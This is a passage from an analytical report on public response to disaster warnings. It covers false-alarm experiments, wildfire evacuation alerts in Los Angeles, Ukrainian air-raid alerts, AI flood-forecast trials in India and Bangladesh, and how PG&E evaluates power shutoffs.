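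The participants could reasonably have reacted more strongly. The exaggerating system was designed so that its warnings gave an average probability of about 70%, but extreme weather followed only about 44% of them. Someone who had worked this out and cared only about the average payout would have offered roughly 150 points less than someone with accurate forecasts, but the actual difference was 25 points. Participants may not have had enough time in nine seasons to learn how unreliable the forecasts were, or they may have preferred to be safe.

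Missed events had a different effect. People who had experienced many misses offered more for protection whether or not they got a warning, perhaps because they had learned that the forecasts were too low. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had expected misses to reduce trust in the whole system, including its warnings. The result matters for setting warning thresholds, since fewer false alarms usually mean more misses.

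LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of simulated nights. Each night, participants saw a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a large penalty. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the study had 354 participants and describes the effect of false alarms as moderate.

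Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. The result for low rates makes sense if advice that rarely gives a false alarm also misses more freezing nights. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change whether people followed the advice, so an agency that cut its false alarm ratio from, say, 75% to 70% might see no change in how people respond.

These experiments are better than the surveys at identifying cause and effect, but they are much less like an emergency. Participants made many decisions in quick succession, learned the result each time and risked very little. A household may get one evacuation order in ten years, and leaving could mean moving an elderly parent or losing a week's pay.

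### Probabilities and explanations

A false alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster was wrong. If a calibrated system issues a warning whenever the risk is 20%, most warnings at that level will be false alarms. Residents who hear only "leave now" may decide that the system is unreliable when nothing happens. They have less reason to do so if the warning also tells them that the risk is one in five.

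The road-salting experiment supports this idea. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when LeClerc and Joslyn added a probability to the forecast, but not when they slightly reduced the number of false alarms.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared giving people probabilities with giving them plain recommendations. In their main study, 240 students each played 100 rounds of a game. In each round, they could pay to avoid a risk or take the chance of losing 100 tokens. The risk varied from round to round but averaged 50%. For half of the students, avoiding the risk cost 75 tokens, so the best choice was to take the chance in a typical round and pay only when the risk was above 75%. Some students saw the probability in each round, some saw a recommendation based on it, some saw both, and some saw neither.

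Recommendations worked better than probabilities when the best choice was the usual one, but worse when the forecast called for a different choice, as an evacuation order does. The cry-wolf effect was stronger with recommendations, and Bolton and Katok think this is because a recommendation sounds more certain than it is. In the 75-token version, at most about a quarter of the recommendations to pay would have been false alarms on average, a much lower share than for US tornado warnings. Giving students both the probability and the recommendation kept most of the benefits of each.

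In a follow-up study, Bolton and Katok told students how the forecaster turned probabilities into recommendations, but found little evidence that this explanation could replace giving the probabilities. Students read the explanation, which described a general rule, before they started. The study didn't test whether residents would respond better next time if officials explained afterward why a particular evacuation had been necessary.

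Giving people probabilities doesn't eliminate the cry-wolf effect. Everyone in the experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues saw a probability, and false alarms still reduced what they would pay. But when the stated probability rose, people who had seen many false alarms raised their offers about as much as the accurate group did, and the probability generally affected offers more than the history of false alarms did. Because nobody got a warning without a probability, the experiment can't show how much worse the cry-wolf effect would have been without one.

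If officials published probabilities during a wildfire, families who would have obeyed a plain evacuation order might also stay because they heard that the chance of fire reaching them was only 20%. Leaving can be worthwhile at that level of risk, because staying could be fatal. Participants in the laboratory knew exactly what they stood to lose and could weigh it against the cost of protection, but a family deciding whether to leave has to guess what it could lose.

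### The Kenneth Fire alert

On January 9, 2025, with several large fires burning in Los Angeles County, officials tried to alert people in West Hills, where the new Kenneth Fire was burning, and in the nearby cities of Calabasas and Agoura Hills. The message went to nearly 10 million county residents and some people in neighboring counties, according to the county's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025). The county's statement calls the message both an evacuation order and a warning, which have different legal meanings in California.

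Robert Garcia, a member of Congress from the area, investigated with 13 colleagues and published a report that May. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), from his office, gives the main findings. The county sent alerts using software from the company Genasys. An outline of the evacuation area should have gone with the message to the federal system that passes alerts to phones. The outline failed to upload, probably because of a network disruption, so the alert went to the whole county. The software did not alert staff that the outline was missing.

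The county canceled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later. But the original wording was vague about where the danger was, so people far from the fire couldn't easily tell that it wasn't meant for them. Genasys has since added safeguards, and the county used a different alert system until January 30. The report recommended more funding, a federal certification program for alert software, and performance standards for phone alerts. It also urged regulators to enforce a December 2026 deadline for phone companies to link alerts to a map showing the emergency and the user's location.

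*From fire to fault* (Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people about phone alerts during the fires and found that the countywide mistake had little effect on trust, although Garcia said that "the public's trust is at stake." People were most unhappy with the alert system when they had to evacuate but got no alert or a late one. People who had received more alerts trusted the system more. The most trusted source was Watch Duty, an app with a fire map that updates as conditions change.

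This evidence is encouraging but preliminary. It comes from a conference poster, and the published abstract doesn't give the number of respondents or the size of any effect. The alert also reached almost everyone in the county, so it would be hard to find similar residents who hadn't received it for comparison. The survey measured self-reported trust, which may not predict whether people will leave next time. Someone could trust the alert system in general but still wait for a second message before leaving.

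People who received more alerts may have trusted them more because they probably lived closer to the fires, where the messages were more useful. The result therefore doesn't rule out alert fatigue, which can build up over months or years, as in wartime Ukraine.

Some residents also got alerts late or more than once, and the two investigations disagree about why. Husker and colleagues report that local parts of the network stored alerts during power outages and sent them when the power came back. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia blames network overload, missing message identifiers and long alert durations, and rejects the earlier theory that cell towers had gone down. A late alert may look to residents like another false alarm or, worse, send them onto the road after the danger has moved.

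The Kenneth Fire alert warned of a real fire and was appropriate for its intended recipients, so it wasn't a false alarm in the forecaster's sense. Residents may also find it easier to forgive an obvious technical error that officials correct within half an hour. The siren in Carnation sounded for more than 40 minutes the first time and then went off by mistake seven more times. Reactions were mixed in Hawaii after officials took 38 minutes to correct a false missile alert in 2018. In a survey cited by Nautilus, at least one person said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time.

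### Close calls

Official records list each warning as either right or wrong, but many warnings fall somewhere in between, as Barnes and colleagues pointed out in a 2007 paper on false alarms and close calls. They proposed treating accuracy as a continuum, which would distinguish a mistake from a reasonable forecast that didn't come true. A *close call* is a warning followed by a danger that came near but did not strike, such as a funnel cloud that never touched the ground.

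The official rules for scoring a warning may not match what residents experience. A warning counts as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area, even if a family ten miles away saw only rain. It counts as a false alarm if the tornado touches down just outside the area or shortly after the warning expires, though some residents may have watched it pass.

Trainor and colleagues asked respondents what a false alarm was. About 41% described a justified warning of something that didn't happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and some accused forecasters of lying. About 7% thought of a test or a malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

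This could explain why people's estimates are so far below the official figures. Suppose a town gets ten tornado warnings. One is followed by a tornado, five by violent storms without a tornado, and four by nothing much. The official false alarm ratio is 90%, but someone who thinks the five storms justified a warning would put it at 40%. This 50-point difference is close to the gap Lim and colleagues found between the actual and perceived ratios, although they didn't test this explanation.

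Respondents in the same surveys said they felt much more relief and gratitude after learning that a tornado warning was false than they felt during the warning, and no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 44% said it would make them more critical of the next warning, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. Taking time to look may be sensible with a hurricane three days away but could be dangerous with a fire an hour away.

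How people define a false alarm may not affect how they respond to warnings. In a regression by Trainor and colleagues, respondents' definitions did not predict whether they had taken protective action. This is only one survey, and it didn't ask whether people thought a particular warning had been a close call.

The response to a wildfire can turn a disaster into a close call. Suppose officials evacuate a neighborhood, and crews use the empty streets to stop the fire at the last row of houses. The residents come home to scorched fences and see how close the fire came. If the crews instead stop the fire behind a ridge five miles away, the residents come home to find nothing changed. They may remember the evacuation as a false alarm, although the fire would have reached them in both cases without the crews. The cry-wolf effect could then be strongest after the most successful responses. We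 can't learn whether this happens from tornado research, because nobody can stop a tornado before it reaches a town.

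## What have deployed warning systems changed?

Most tornado studies rely on people's own reports of what they did. Phone location data can show how people moved in the minutes after an alert, and a very large study used such data to examine responses to air-raid alerts in Ukraine. Those alerts come from the military's detection of aircraft and missiles, not from an AI forecast, but the study is good evidence of how the public responds to repeated warnings. A randomized trial in Bihar, India, tested flood warnings based on AI forecasts. In the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, officials had to order evacuations without a usable forecast or a view of the fire.

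### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

After Russia invaded in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies built an app called Air Alert with support from the Ministry of Digital Transformation. Users choose a region, and the app sounds an alarm when an air alert begins there, even on a silenced phone. Sirens and Telegram channels carry the same alerts. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) matched 3,256 alerts from March to September 2022 with location records from about 17 million devices, roughly 60% of those in the country.

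They ran an event study, measuring how far phones moved in each minute from 10 minutes before each alert to 30 minutes after. Ukrainians knew that attacks were likely but couldn't predict the minute of an alert, because they didn't have the military's detection systems. The weather, the time of day and the state of the war change very little in 40 minutes, so a sudden jump in movement right after an alert is almost certainly a response to it. Movement was steady in the 10 minutes before the alerts and rose sharply afterward. The steady movement beforehand suggests that people weren't already reacting to explosions or rumors.

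This is strong evidence that the alerts made people move. It doesn't show how much the app contributed, because the sirens and Telegram messages went out at the same time. People had downloaded the app about 5.3 million times by September, so many of the 17 million devices probably didn't have it.

### Why the response weakened

People responded strongly to alerts from March to June and much less from July to September. Their phones lost altitude after alerts in the first two months, but by the later months the change was close to zero. This makes it less likely that people were moving less because they had found shelter closer to home, since going down to a basement instead of running to a distant shelter would still have lowered their phones.

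Some people may have stayed indoors and followed the "rule of two walls," keeping at least two walls between themselves and the outside. To test this, Van Dijcke and colleagues separately analyzed phones that stayed at least 100 meters from home throughout the period around the alert and phones that were already moving. Few of these people could have been sheltering at home, yet the response weakened by almost the same amount in both groups.

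The researchers also tested whether the cry-wolf effect explained the decline in response. They calculated how often alerts in each area had been false over the previous 14 days and split the alerts at the median. If false alarms were the cause, the response should have fallen less where alerts had been more accurate. It fell by a similar amount in both groups, and using 7 or 3 days instead of 14 made no difference.

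They then split the alerts by how long the area had spent under alert in the previous three weeks. In March and April, time under alert made little difference to the response. Later, the response fell further in areas that had spent more time under alert. This pattern is consistent with *alert fatigue*, a fall in response caused by repeated or prolonged alerting, whether or not the alerts were correct.

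The case for fatigue is reasonable but weaker than the evidence that people responded to alerts at all. The researchers call the extra decline in the heavily alerted areas marginal, and those areas weren't assigned at random. The false-alarm test could also have missed an effect, because if most alerts were false in both groups, people in both could have lost trust in them at the same rate. And an alert for a whole region can be correct while the chance of a missile hitting any one street is tiny. People who learned this over several months might stop running to shelters even if they weren't tired of alerts.

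Two other results fit that explanation at least as well. Around national holidays such as Victory Day, the government warned the whole country of credible threats, and people responded about 50% more strongly than usual to local alerts on those days. (Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe the response as nearly twice as large.) People responded about half as strongly if they were 275 kilometers farther from the front line. Both results suggest that people could still react when they thought the danger was greater.

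Whatever the cause, the same alert led to less sheltering in August than in March. A model trained on the first months of the war would have overestimated sheltering in the summer and so underestimated casualties.

### From movement to casualties

The estimate that alerts prevented many casualties depends on several further steps:

1. Using data from the early months, the researchers estimated how many fewer violent events with civilian casualties followed an alert when people moved more.
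2. They converted events into numbers of casualties using a second database of the conflict.
3. They assumed how much people would have moved if there had been no alert.
4. They combined these figures with the number of alerts and the intensity of the fighting over time.

If nobody would have moved without an alert, the response to alerts prevented an estimated 1,617 casualties, equal to 45% of those that occurred. If people would have moved anyway as much as they did after alerts in the final months, the estimate is 1,269, or 35%. Both percentages are relative to observed casualties, although the researchers sometimes describe them as percentages of potential casualties. The two estimates equal about 31% and 26% of the casualties that would have occurred without the alerts.

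The researchers measured only the movement directly. The first step relies on a correlation that confounding could exaggerate. When a missile arrives a minute after the alert, people have no time to move and more of them get hurt, so movement would look more protective than it is. The third step is an assumption that no data from the war can check. The researchers also estimate that a further 8% to 15% of observed casualties would have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at the start, but this estimate relies on the same correlation. The alerts very plausibly saved many lives, but the percentages could be quite wrong.

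### Flood forecasts in Bihar

Google's flood forecasting system uses AI to learn from past and current weather and river data. Google has sent the system's warnings to Android phones in India since 2018, but many people in the flood-prone villages of Bihar never see them. J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* cites a 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages in which only about one respondent in five used a smartphone.

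Jagnani and Pande (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, registered a trial that tests the use of trained volunteers to spread flood warnings. It covers 319 panchayats, which are local councils for two to five villages each, in 12 districts. The trial randomly assigned 160 of them to get volunteers from Yuganter, a local nonprofit. When Google's system predicts a flood, the volunteers spread the word by loudspeaker, phone, text message and door-to-door visits. In the other 159 panchayats, people with Android phones get the same alert, but there are no volunteers.

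Random assignment makes this a fair test of the volunteers, but it can't measure the effect of the forecasts because both groups have them. A forecast from a conventional flood model might have worked just as well if the same volunteers had delivered it.

The first results came from a survey of 634 households after the 2022 flood season. Households with volunteers received 2.37 more alerts on average and were 46.5% more likely to receive an alert before the water arrived. *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025), by the research organization IDinsight, gives newer figures for 2022 and adds the 2023 season, for which IDinsight surveyed 5,582 households.

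| Households with volunteers, compared with those without | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts per household | 2.40 (294% more) | 3.52 (503% more) |
| More likely to receive any alert | 26% | 71% |
| More likely to receive one before the water | 45% | 83% |
| More likely to trust alerts completely | 56% | 91% |

Based on the percentages, households without volunteers received fewer than one alert per season on average, and those with volunteers received three or four. In 2022, volunteers roughly quadrupled the number of alerts but raised the chance of getting any alert by only 26%, so much of their effort must have gone into repeat warnings to people who would have been alerted anyway. They reached more new households in 2023.

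Trust rose with the number of alerts, unlike the response in Ukraine. This may be because four alerts in a monsoon season are very different from months of air raids, or because people find a warning from a neighbor easier to believe than one from a phone. The trial can't separate these explanations, and it measured stated trust, not response.

The evidence on harm is promising but harder to interpret. Households in the volunteer group spent about 6,890 rupees less on treating illness and 1,730 rupees less on treating injuries, which IDinsight reports as reductions of 35.5% and 8.9%. Both percentages imply the same baseline of about 19,400 rupees, so they may be shares of total medical spending. In that case, spending on illness alone would have fallen by more than 35.5%. The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on the program would save households $12 to $36 in medical costs in a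 severe flood season.

Among the worst-flooded households, those with volunteers also scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on measures of economic well-being, a small improvement. They were less likely to take out loans, mortgage assets or cut back on essentials. Whether this comparison is fair depends on how the researchers identified the worst-flooded households. Water depth would be a good measure because volunteers can't change it. If they used reported losses instead, a household that moved its grain and animals in time would no longer count as badly hit, and the comparison would leave out some of the people the warnings helped most.

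IDinsight also reports better preparation and health among the households that received the most alerts. This is weaker evidence than comparing the two randomized groups, because households that receive more alerts may differ in other ways, such as living closer to the volunteer. The survey teams reached about 79% of the households in the sample, so the results could also be biased if the volunteers affected who was available to answer.

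IDinsight describes all of these as early results. The trial's registry entry still listed it as ongoing in September 2025, with an end date of July 2026.

### A trial with four groups in Bangladesh

The nonprofit GiveDirectly designed a trial that could measure a forecast's effect more directly. According to Rest of World's *AI Forecasts Unlock Aid for Farmers Before Floods Strike*, GiveDirectly planned to run the trial in northern Bangladesh in 2026 with more than 100,000 families, partly with money from Google's philanthropic arm. Google's forecasts give five days' notice, compared with three from the national flood center. GiveDirectly planned to check Google's forecasts against river gauges and act when more than half of a village was likely to flood.

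One group of families would get $85 before the flood, a second would get it afterward, a third would get only a warning, and a fourth would get nothing. Comparing the warning-only group with the group that gets nothing would show what the warning achieves, which the Bihar trial can't show. Comparing the warning-only group with the group paid before the flood would show how much more people can do with a warning if they also have money. Idris Mollah, a farmer on a river island in the trial area, told Rest of World that with cash he would store food and strengthen his house, but with only a forecast he would talk to his family and neighbors and do what he could.

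The fourth group would still get some warnings. Mollah already hears about floods from aid workers, neighbors and a friend's television. If families in the same village were in different groups, those with a warning would probably tell the others. These warnings would make the forecast look less useful than it would be to people who had no other warning.

The payments would also shift the cost of a false alarm from families to GiveDirectly, which would have paid them $85 for a flood that never came. A family that receives only a warning might sell its animals and bear the loss itself, so a result from the cash groups might not apply to a system that sends only warnings.

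### The Eaton Fire, hour by hour

The evidence from Los Angeles is observational. The Palisades Fire started on the morning of January 7, 2025, and the Eaton Fire started that evening above Altadena. The January fires killed 31 people and destroyed about 16,000 structures, according to MyNewsLA's *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response* (2026). The Eaton Fire killed 19 people, all but one of them west of Lake Avenue, which runs north to south through Altadena.

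Several organizations have reconstructed that night. The consulting firm McChrystal Group interviewed 147 people for the county's Board of Supervisors, according to Los Angeles County's *LA County Releases After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies*. The Fire Safety Research Institute produced a timeline for the state. Another consulting firm, Citygate Associates, investigated the delay in evacuating west Altadena at the request of the county fire department. Its findings are in Los Angeles County's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (May 2026).

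| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:18 p.m. | The fire starts in Eaton Canyon |
| 6:45 p.m. | High winds halt firefighting flights |
| 7:26 p.m. | First evacuation orders, including five Altadena zones, all east of Lake Avenue |
| 9:30 p.m. | First signs of spread to the west |
| From 10:22 p.m. | Radio calls report fire spreading west toward Lake Avenue |
| 12:55 a.m. | First confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue |
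| 2:18 a.m. | Commanders hear that the fire is moving west and start choosing new zones |
| 3:25 a.m. | First evacuation orders west of Lake Avenue |
| 5:13 a.m. | The main fire front is one block west of Lake Avenue |

The 9:30 and 10:22 entries come from the state timeline, as reported in a Los Angeles Times story carried by Magzter. According to the same story, west Altadena never got a warning before the evacuation order.

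The 3:25 a.m. orders came 1 hour and 48 minutes before satellite data placed the main front across Lake Avenue, but two and a half hours after the first confirmed building fire there. The wind was carrying embers and bringing down power lines well ahead of the front. An agency would therefore count the orders as on time if it measured against the front's arrival, but late if it measured against the first building fire.

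### Who left, and when

*Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* estimates how many people left during both fires. Facebook counts the users who share their location, grouped by eight-hour block and by squares about 2.4 kilometers wide. The researchers compared the daytime count on January 8 with the usual count before the fires, and treated the shortfall as people who had evacuated.

The evacuation rate ranged from 0% to 95% across the squares and was higher near the fires. In areas under evacuation orders, the average peaked at about 60% for the Palisades Fire and 40% for the Eaton Fire. The average was lower in areas that had only a warning. Residents who got their orders late or at night were less likely to leave. In west Altadena, the rate rose only around the time of the 3:25 a.m. order and peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m.

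The difference between east and west Altadena is what we would expect if orders cause people to leave, but several things changed at once. The late orders were also the nighttime orders, so the study can't show whether people stayed because the order came late or because they were asleep. The 3:25 a.m. order also fell in the middle of an eight-hour block when fire was spreading into the neighborhood, so the flames must have caused some of the departures. A phone that lost power or signal would also count as an evacuee. On the other hand, Facebook blends the counts of neighboring squares to protect privacy, so the true contrast between east and west may have been greater.

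The study's figures for delay are less reliable than its evacuation rates. Its formula treats everyone absent in an eight-hour block as if they had left in that block. A family that left as soon as the order came and was still away 8, 16 and 24 hours later would add 48 hours to the total delay instead of zero. This could be why the study finds the longest delays close to the fires, even though it also finds that people there left earlier. Its curves of cumulative departures have the same problem. If everyone left at once and stayed away for three days, the curve would show only a third of them gone after the first day.

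East Altadena got evacuation orders eight hours before west Altadena, and one person died in the east, compared with 18 in the west. Earlier orders would very likely have saved lives in the west, but the difference of 17 deaths doesn't measure how many, because the fire behaved differently on the two sides. In the west, according to Citygate, the wind blew straight down the canyons and along streets lined with old houses and trees, and the fire spread from building to building.

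Accurate information about the fire may also have made the harm worse by keeping people at home. The phrase "The fire is moving east" spread on social media that night, and it was a fair description of the early evening. In its account of the McChrystal review, Los Angeles County says the phrase made some Altadena residents complacent and reluctant to leave. People west of Lake Avenue seem to have treated a report of where the fire had been going as a forecast that it wouldn't reach them. They could have drawn the same conclusion from not having an evacuation order, since every neighbor to the east had one.

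### The dispute over the delay

McChrystal's original review suggested there was an earlier chance to evacuate. Fire department staff in the field recalled telling commanders shortly before midnight that evacuation orders should go out along the foothills of Altadena, as far west as La Cañada. The commanders didn't recall this and said the fire wasn't moving that way at the time.

Citygate concluded that there had been "no failure" to request the orders sooner. It traced the disputed conversation to a six-minute phone call at 11:24 p.m. In text messages just after the call, the operations chief named two zones to evacuate, both in Sierra Madre, on the eastern side of the fire. The county had already ordered those zones to evacuate at 11:08. Citygate also argued that the chief would have followed up on any unmet request for orders in Altadena.

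McChrystal Group then interviewed staff again and rewrote the paragraph. The amended *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) still reports that field staff recall making the suggestion, but it now states that the texts do not confirm this. McChrystal did not change any of its findings or recommendations, including its criticism of outdated policies and inconsistent practices.

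The texts are good evidence that the commanders were worried about Sierra Madre, but they can't establish everything said in the six-minute phone call. The broader conclusion that nobody could reasonably have acted sooner also depends on what happened before the call. According to the state's timeline, firefighters had been reporting westward spread on the radio for an hour by then. Citygate responds that crews were busy with burning homes in the east and that fallen power lines probably caused the early fires in the west. That may explain why commanders didn't see the pattern, but residents whose houses were burning needed to leave regardless of how the fires started.

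LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds 'no failure' by officials* quotes Zaire Calvin, who lost his sister and his home, as saying the report felt like another "slap in the face." An earlier Associated Press analysis, quoted in WBHM's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources*, found that evacuation orders for some Altadena neighborhoods came long after houses there burned down.

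Later reviews have been more critical than Citygate's. In October 2026, the Fire Safety Research Institute published a second report of more than 700 pages. According to Becker's *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds* (2026), it describes a system that was not designed for this kind of wind-driven fire, while MyNewsLA emphasizes the report's findings that city and county agencies failed to plan, communicate and respond. The state auditor then cited delayed evacuation alerts and gaps in planning, according to MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026). These conclusions are compatible with Citygate's narrower point that the commanders on duty acted on what they knew, but the reviews differ on whether the agencies should have arranged to have more information.

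### Would a forecast have helped?

Citygate concluded that a model of the fire's spread would not have led to earlier orders, for two reasons. The models that fire agencies use work only for burning vegetation, so they can't predict how a fire moves from house to house. They also need regular observations of the real fire to correct their errors, and analysts had none because aircraft were grounded, including the state's observation plane, which collects data for a larger computer model.

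Both limits apply, but the first matters less for deciding whether to evacuate west Altadena than for predicting the damage there. The fire burned vegetation in the mountains throughout the evening before it reached the houses. A forecast that it might come out of the western canyons by morning would have justified a warning, even if the model couldn't predict which streets would burn.

The lack of observations was a more serious problem, though some existed. FireGuard, a National Guard program, maps the hottest parts of a fire from satellite images every 15 to 45 minutes. Its maps show that the fire moved a long way west through the mountains between 9:08 and 9:52 p.m. The commanders did not have those maps that night, and Citygate used them afterward to work out where the fire had been. Getting them to the command post might have helped more than a better spread model, and would also have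 provided observations for correcting a model's forecasts.

Without a model, officials based their forecast partly on experience. The first alerts stopped at Lake Avenue in part because the Kinneloa Fire of 1993, in the same mountains, had moved east. That fire destroyed 196 buildings but did not spread deep into the neighborhoods. Crews stopped it mostly at or after dawn, when they had aircraft and a clear view of the fire. The 1993 fire was therefore a poor guide to a night fire that nobody could see from the air, and a model trained on it would have had the same weakness.

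A better forecast also would not have sped up the rest of the process. After the radio report at 2:18 a.m., commanders took about 40 minutes to choose the zones and pass them to the county's emergency staff, who took about 25 more to send the orders. Citygate recommends that in future fires one specialist work only on gathering information and telling commanders when their plan may be failing.

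## How can a forecast be scored when the disaster was prevented?

When a power company turns off its lines in high winds to keep them from starting a fire, reviewers may have no disaster to study afterward, unlike those who reviewed the Eaton Fire.

California's power companies call this a public safety power shutoff (PSPS). Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) still relies on these shutoffs, and in October 2026 it cut power to nearly 70,000 customers, according to CBS News' *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power across California amid fire concerns* (2026).

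### A forecast in three steps

PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) explains how the company decides. It considers a shutoff only in dry, windy weather, with sustained winds above 19 miles per hour and relative humidity below 30%, among other conditions. Its models then estimate three probabilities for each location:

1. The weather causes an outage. PG&E trained this model on about 650,000 past outages.
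2. The outage starts a fire.
3. The fire becomes large or catastrophic.

Multiplying the three gives the risk of a catastrophic fire. PG&E adjusts this risk for known problems with trees and equipment. PG&E may also cut power where an ignition is unlikely but simulated fires spread fast and burn intensely.

A shutoff affects the three forecasts differently. Wind still drops trees on lines that carry no current, so PG&E can compare the first forecast with the damage its crews find. This check is imperfect because a branch that brushes a wire and blows away might have caused a fire with the power on, but leaves no damage for them to find. PG&E can't check the second and third forecasts at all on a line with no power.

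### Simulating the fires that didn't start

PG&E fills this gap with a simulation. PG&E's *Why We Do PSPS* (2023) describes the steps:

1. Once the weather clears, crews patrol the lines by air and on the ground.
2. They photograph any damage, or any hazard such as a limb caught in the wires, and record its location.
3. Staff at the company's emergency center verify the reports.
4. Meteorologists enter the location and the weather there into a fire model. Scott Strenfel, who heads the team, says it then "drops a match on it" and simulates the next 24 hours.

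The best-documented case is the shutoff of October 26–29, 2019, during the Kincade Fire. About 941,000 customers lost power, for an average of 55 hours. The state's utility regulator hired the fire modeling company Technosylva to estimate what the shutoff had prevented. PG&E reported 441 places where it thought the damage would probably have caused arcing, in which current jumps through the air and can throw sparks. Of these, 422 were inside the shutoff areas, and Technosylva simulated a fire from each. Technosylva's *2019 PSPS Event Wildfire Risk Analysis Report* (2021) gives these results:

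| | All 422 fires | Average fire | Highest for any one fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 421,271 | 998 | 13,384 |
| Buildings affected | 257,570 | 610 | 6,927 |
| Acres burned | 3,056,346 | 7,242 | 73,508 |

These were the highest losses for any of the 2019 shutoffs that Technosylva analyzed, and the company concluded that the decision to cut power seemed reasonable. "Affected" means that the simulated fire reached people or buildings, not that it killed the people or destroyed the buildings.

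The losses were very uneven. One fire near Vacaville affected 13,384 people, but 115 of the 422 fires affected fewer than 100 people each, and 16 affected nobody. Technosylva suggested that shutting off power may not be worthwhile in some areas. The ranking of the fires is probably more reliable than the totals, because an error that inflates every fire by the same proportion wouldn't change it.

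### Why the totals are too high

Technosylva assumed that all 422 faults would have started fires. PG&E's own forecasts don't assume this, which is why they include the second probability. We can estimate it roughly by comparing yearly averages of outages and ignitions. The 650,000 outages cover about 17 years. *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025) counts 4,266 ignitions on PG&E's lines from 2015 to 2023. This gives about one ignition for every 80 outages.

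A tree on a live wire in a dry windstorm is much more dangerous than the average outage, so one in 80 is too low a rate for October 2019. But the totals depend heavily on the rate. If one fault in four had started an average fire, about 106 fires would have burned 764,000 acres. At one in 80, five fires would have burned 38,000 acres, about half the area of the Kincade Fire. Even five fires could have been a catastrophe if one of them had been the fire near Vacaville.

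The simulations also leave out firefighting. Warner and colleagues report that only 4.5% of PG&E's ignitions from 2015 to 2023 grew beyond ten acres, while the average simulated fire burned 7,242 acres. Many of the real fires started in milder weather, so we'd expect some difference. But the simulated total for one shutoff is more than twice the 1.3 million acres that they attribute to PG&E's local distribution lines for the whole period. On the other hand, hundreds of simultaneous fires would have overwhelmed the crews, and the simulations stop after 24 hours, whereas the Kincade Fire lasted 13 days.

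The totals include some land and buildings more than once. Each total is 422 times the average, so Technosylva must have added the fires up separately, and its maps show some fires burning inside others. For some faults, it also moved the ignition time to when the weather was worst within 12 hours.

The report is also inconsistent. It gives the size of the third-worst fire as 30,076 acres in one place and 8,162 in another, where it also dates the start to October 9, more than two weeks before the shutoff. It says both that Technosylva ran 100 simulations for every fault and that it did so only for the most significant ones. The regulator's cover letter says its staff did not independently validate the findings and that publishing the report is not an endorsement.

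PG&E's staff alone decided which damage would have caused arcing. They had an incentive to count generously, since the company has to justify its shutoffs to the regulator. PG&E now uses Technosylva's simulations to decide where to cut power and to estimate what the shutoff prevented. If the simulations overestimate how fast fire spreads through some kinds of terrain, PG&E will cut power there too often, and the same error will make those shutoffs look successful.

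In 2023 PG&E wrote that the modeling showed the 2019 shutoff "had prevented fires that would have burned more than 3 million acres." Strenfel was more careful about the August 2023 shutoff featured in the same article, saying "we don't know for a fact that this would have caused an ignition."

### One broken wire, or none

That shutoff affected 3,900 customers, and crews found one damaged spot, where a broken tie wire had let a power line come loose. From this damage, PG&E simulated a 4,700-acre fire in an area with 86 buildings and 65 residents. In July 2026, PG&E cut power to 5,186 customers, recorded gusts of up to 55 miles per hour and found no damage or hazards. With no damage to base a simulation on, the second shutoff counts as having prevented nothing under this method.

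But the July decision could still have been correct, because when a calibrated forecast gives a one-in-five chance of dangerous damage, crews will usually find none. PG&E would learn more by adding up the damage it forecast over many shutoffs and comparing the total with what crews found. Publicizing single cases makes the forecasts harder to judge. After a November shutoff of about 21,000 customers, crews recorded 11 instances of damage and other hazards. PG&E's *'What If' Simulation Shows Potential Disaster Averted by Recent Power Shutoff* features a simulated fire from one of them, a massive tree that had knocked lines to the ground.

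### The harm from the outage

Technosylva left the harm done by the shutoff out of its analysis and said someone should study it. Abatzoglou (2020) estimates that the 2019 outages totaled 12 million person-days. Losing power is more dangerous in hot weather, and *De-energization as maladaptation* found that some California shutoffs between October 2021 and September 2024 coincided with temperatures of at least 32°C. Resources for the Future, a research organization, notes that households may prepare for shutoffs by buying gas-powered generators, which could also start fires.

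The harm from power shutoffs also falls unevenly. *Equity and Adaptation to Wildfire Risk* (Vilgalys, 2023) found that two of California's three largest private utilities shut off power more often on lines serving poorer communities. The study didn't estimate the shutoffs' benefits, because that would have meant predicting the size and damage of fires that never started.

Before it cuts power, PG&E now compares the harm a fire could do with the harm of an outage. Its software calculates one cost from the people and buildings in simulated fires and another from the length of the outage and the number of customers, then divides the fire cost by the outage cost. A result above one supports a shutoff, and in July 2026 all 24 local circuits under consideration had results above one. The calculation uses the largest simulated impacts, which favors a shutoff, but PG&E argues that it can also understate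 the danger because it simulates only eight hours of fire. The company's meteorologist may therefore recommend a shutoff even when the outage cost is higher.

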